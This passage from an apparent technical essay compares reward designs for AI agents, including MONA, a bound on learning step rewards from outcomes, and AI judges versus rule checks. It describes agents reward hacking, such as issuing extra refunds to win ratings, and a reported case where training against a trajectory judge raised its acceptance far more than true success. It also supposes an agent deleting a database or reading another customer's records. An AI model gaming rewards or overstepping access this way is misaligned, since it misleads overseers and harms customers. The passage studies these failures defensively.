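where $R$ is the outcome, $\bar R$ a running average of outcomes, $p_k$ the step's share of attention and $C$ a confidence value between 0 and 1. The shares add up to 1, so the extra rewards total at most 0.25 however long the run is. On 274 simulated household tasks, success rose from 91.2% to 97.1%. A version that assigned shares by position in the run reached only 92.3%, so attention did add something. Results on an online shopping test were mixed.

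In *AttnSR*, the outcome alone determines the sign of the reward. If the refund run counts as a failure, the first refund may get a large penalty, even though it was correct, because later steps refer back to it. Attention indicates which steps influenced the ending, but not whether that influence was good.

Judging each step separately can also prevent a kind of reward hacking. An agent trained on customer ratings might learn that giving an extra refund early in a conversation leads to a better rating at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the refund for the better rating, so it reinforces giving the refund even if nobody watching that step would have understood its purpose.

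*MONA* (2025) breaks this link by giving each step credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, not for later rewards. The overseer bases approval on an estimate of how much the step helps the rest of the run, so the agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. If an agent issued an early refund to win a good rating, the rating would not add to the credit for that step.

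The agent can still exploit mistakes in the approval of a single step. *MONA* accepts this, arguing that single-step hacking is easier to deal with than a plan spread over many steps. Another likely drawback is that a good step gets no credit if the overseer doesn't recognise its value, even if it later turns out well. The overseer also needs to see the history, because someone who sees only the second $90 refund has no reason to disapprove.

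The other designs use step scores to help an agent pursue a distant outcome. *MONA* uses them to keep the agent from learning to pursue it in ways its overseer doesn't understand. That would still be a reason to use *MONA* even if agents could learn efficiently from outcomes alone.

### Learning steps from outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that learning from outcomes need not be much harder than learning from step labels. Their method takes runs that have only a total score and fits a step reward function whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, much as one could work out grocery prices from enough receipts that list the items but show only the total price. Training then uses the fitted step rewards as if a judge had provided them.

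Their main theorem limits the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy $\pi$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average total reward according to the fitted function. $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $n$ the number of runs and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that collected the data. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

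Doubling the number of steps, $H$, requires eight times as many runs to keep the same bound. Earlier analyses suggested a much worse dependence on $H$ because they compared the probabilities of whole trajectories. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, it is about a million times as likely to produce that trajectory. The new bound depends on the corresponding probability ratio for single states and actions, which can be far smaller if different runs pass through the same states.

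The result has three main assumptions:

- The total reward is a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action.
- The true step reward function is one of the candidates.
- The data include the states and actions that the new policy will reach, often enough to keep $C$ small.

The refund example shows how the first and third assumptions can conflict. If the state leaves out past refunds, the true reward isn't a sum of step rewards, so the first assumption fails. If the state contains the whole record, the first assumption can hold, but the last state and action then identify the entire trajectory, so $C$ again compares whole trajectories and can be as large as in the earlier analyses.

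A state that includes only the number of refunds paid satisfies both, but someone has to know in advance that this number matters. The theorem therefore guarantees less than it first seems to for language-model agents, whose state is usually the full text. Learning from outcomes may still work in practice, because the bound describes the worst case and a model may generalise between similar records.

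Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from limits of the training algorithms, not from missing information in the outcomes. Even if they are right, their argument is about how many runs training needs, and a shop that wants to stop the second refund still needs a judge that works during the run.

### Where the comparison with video holds and breaks

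The step judge misses the repeated refund for the same reason that a frame score misses flicker, and better pooling doesn't help in either case. Averaging can also hide a step that the judge correctly marked as bad, just as it hides nine broken frames. But most agent judges already receive the history, which many video metrics don't. These judges' errors are more often like those of the video reward models that had enough frames to detect repeated pictures but still scored the stuttering clip higher.

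An agent's actions change what happens next, while a frame has no effect on later frames, so the frame-shuffling test is harder to apply to agents. A shuffled record of the refund run might show a bank balance falling before the payment that reduced it, and a judge could spot that mismatch without understanding why the order of the actions matters. A fair test would have to rerun the actions in the new order. An agent's actions can also do lasting damage, such as deleting a file, whereas a broken picture matters little once the video recovers.

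Steps also differ in importance far more than frames do. Every frame is on screen for the same length of time, so weighting frames equally is a reasonable starting point. But if an agent reads 30 files and then deletes a customer database, the deletion should count for much more than one thirty-first of the run. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. If an agent puts three harmless commands into one step instead of issuing them separately, its run has fewer steps, so the same mistake lowers its average score more.

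Agents' biggest advantage over video is that their success may be checkable. Video quality ultimately depends on what viewers think, but an evaluator can look up whether the customer's account shows a total refund of $90. Checking the balance would catch the triple refund without judging any step.

Automatic rules can be wrong too. Wan and colleagues report 71 runs on which an AI judge disagreed with the rules of a computer-use benchmark. A person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48 of them. But agents can learn to exploit a judge that replaces the rules. In the same paper, training with an existing trajectory judge as the reward raised the share of runs that this judge accepted by 30 percentage points, but the share that passed the rules by only 5. With *SeekJudge* as the reward, the increases were 14 and 10 points.

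A final check also covers only the result it measures. If the agent opened another customer's records before paying the correct $90, the balance would still look right, and only a judge that examined the steps could catch the problem.
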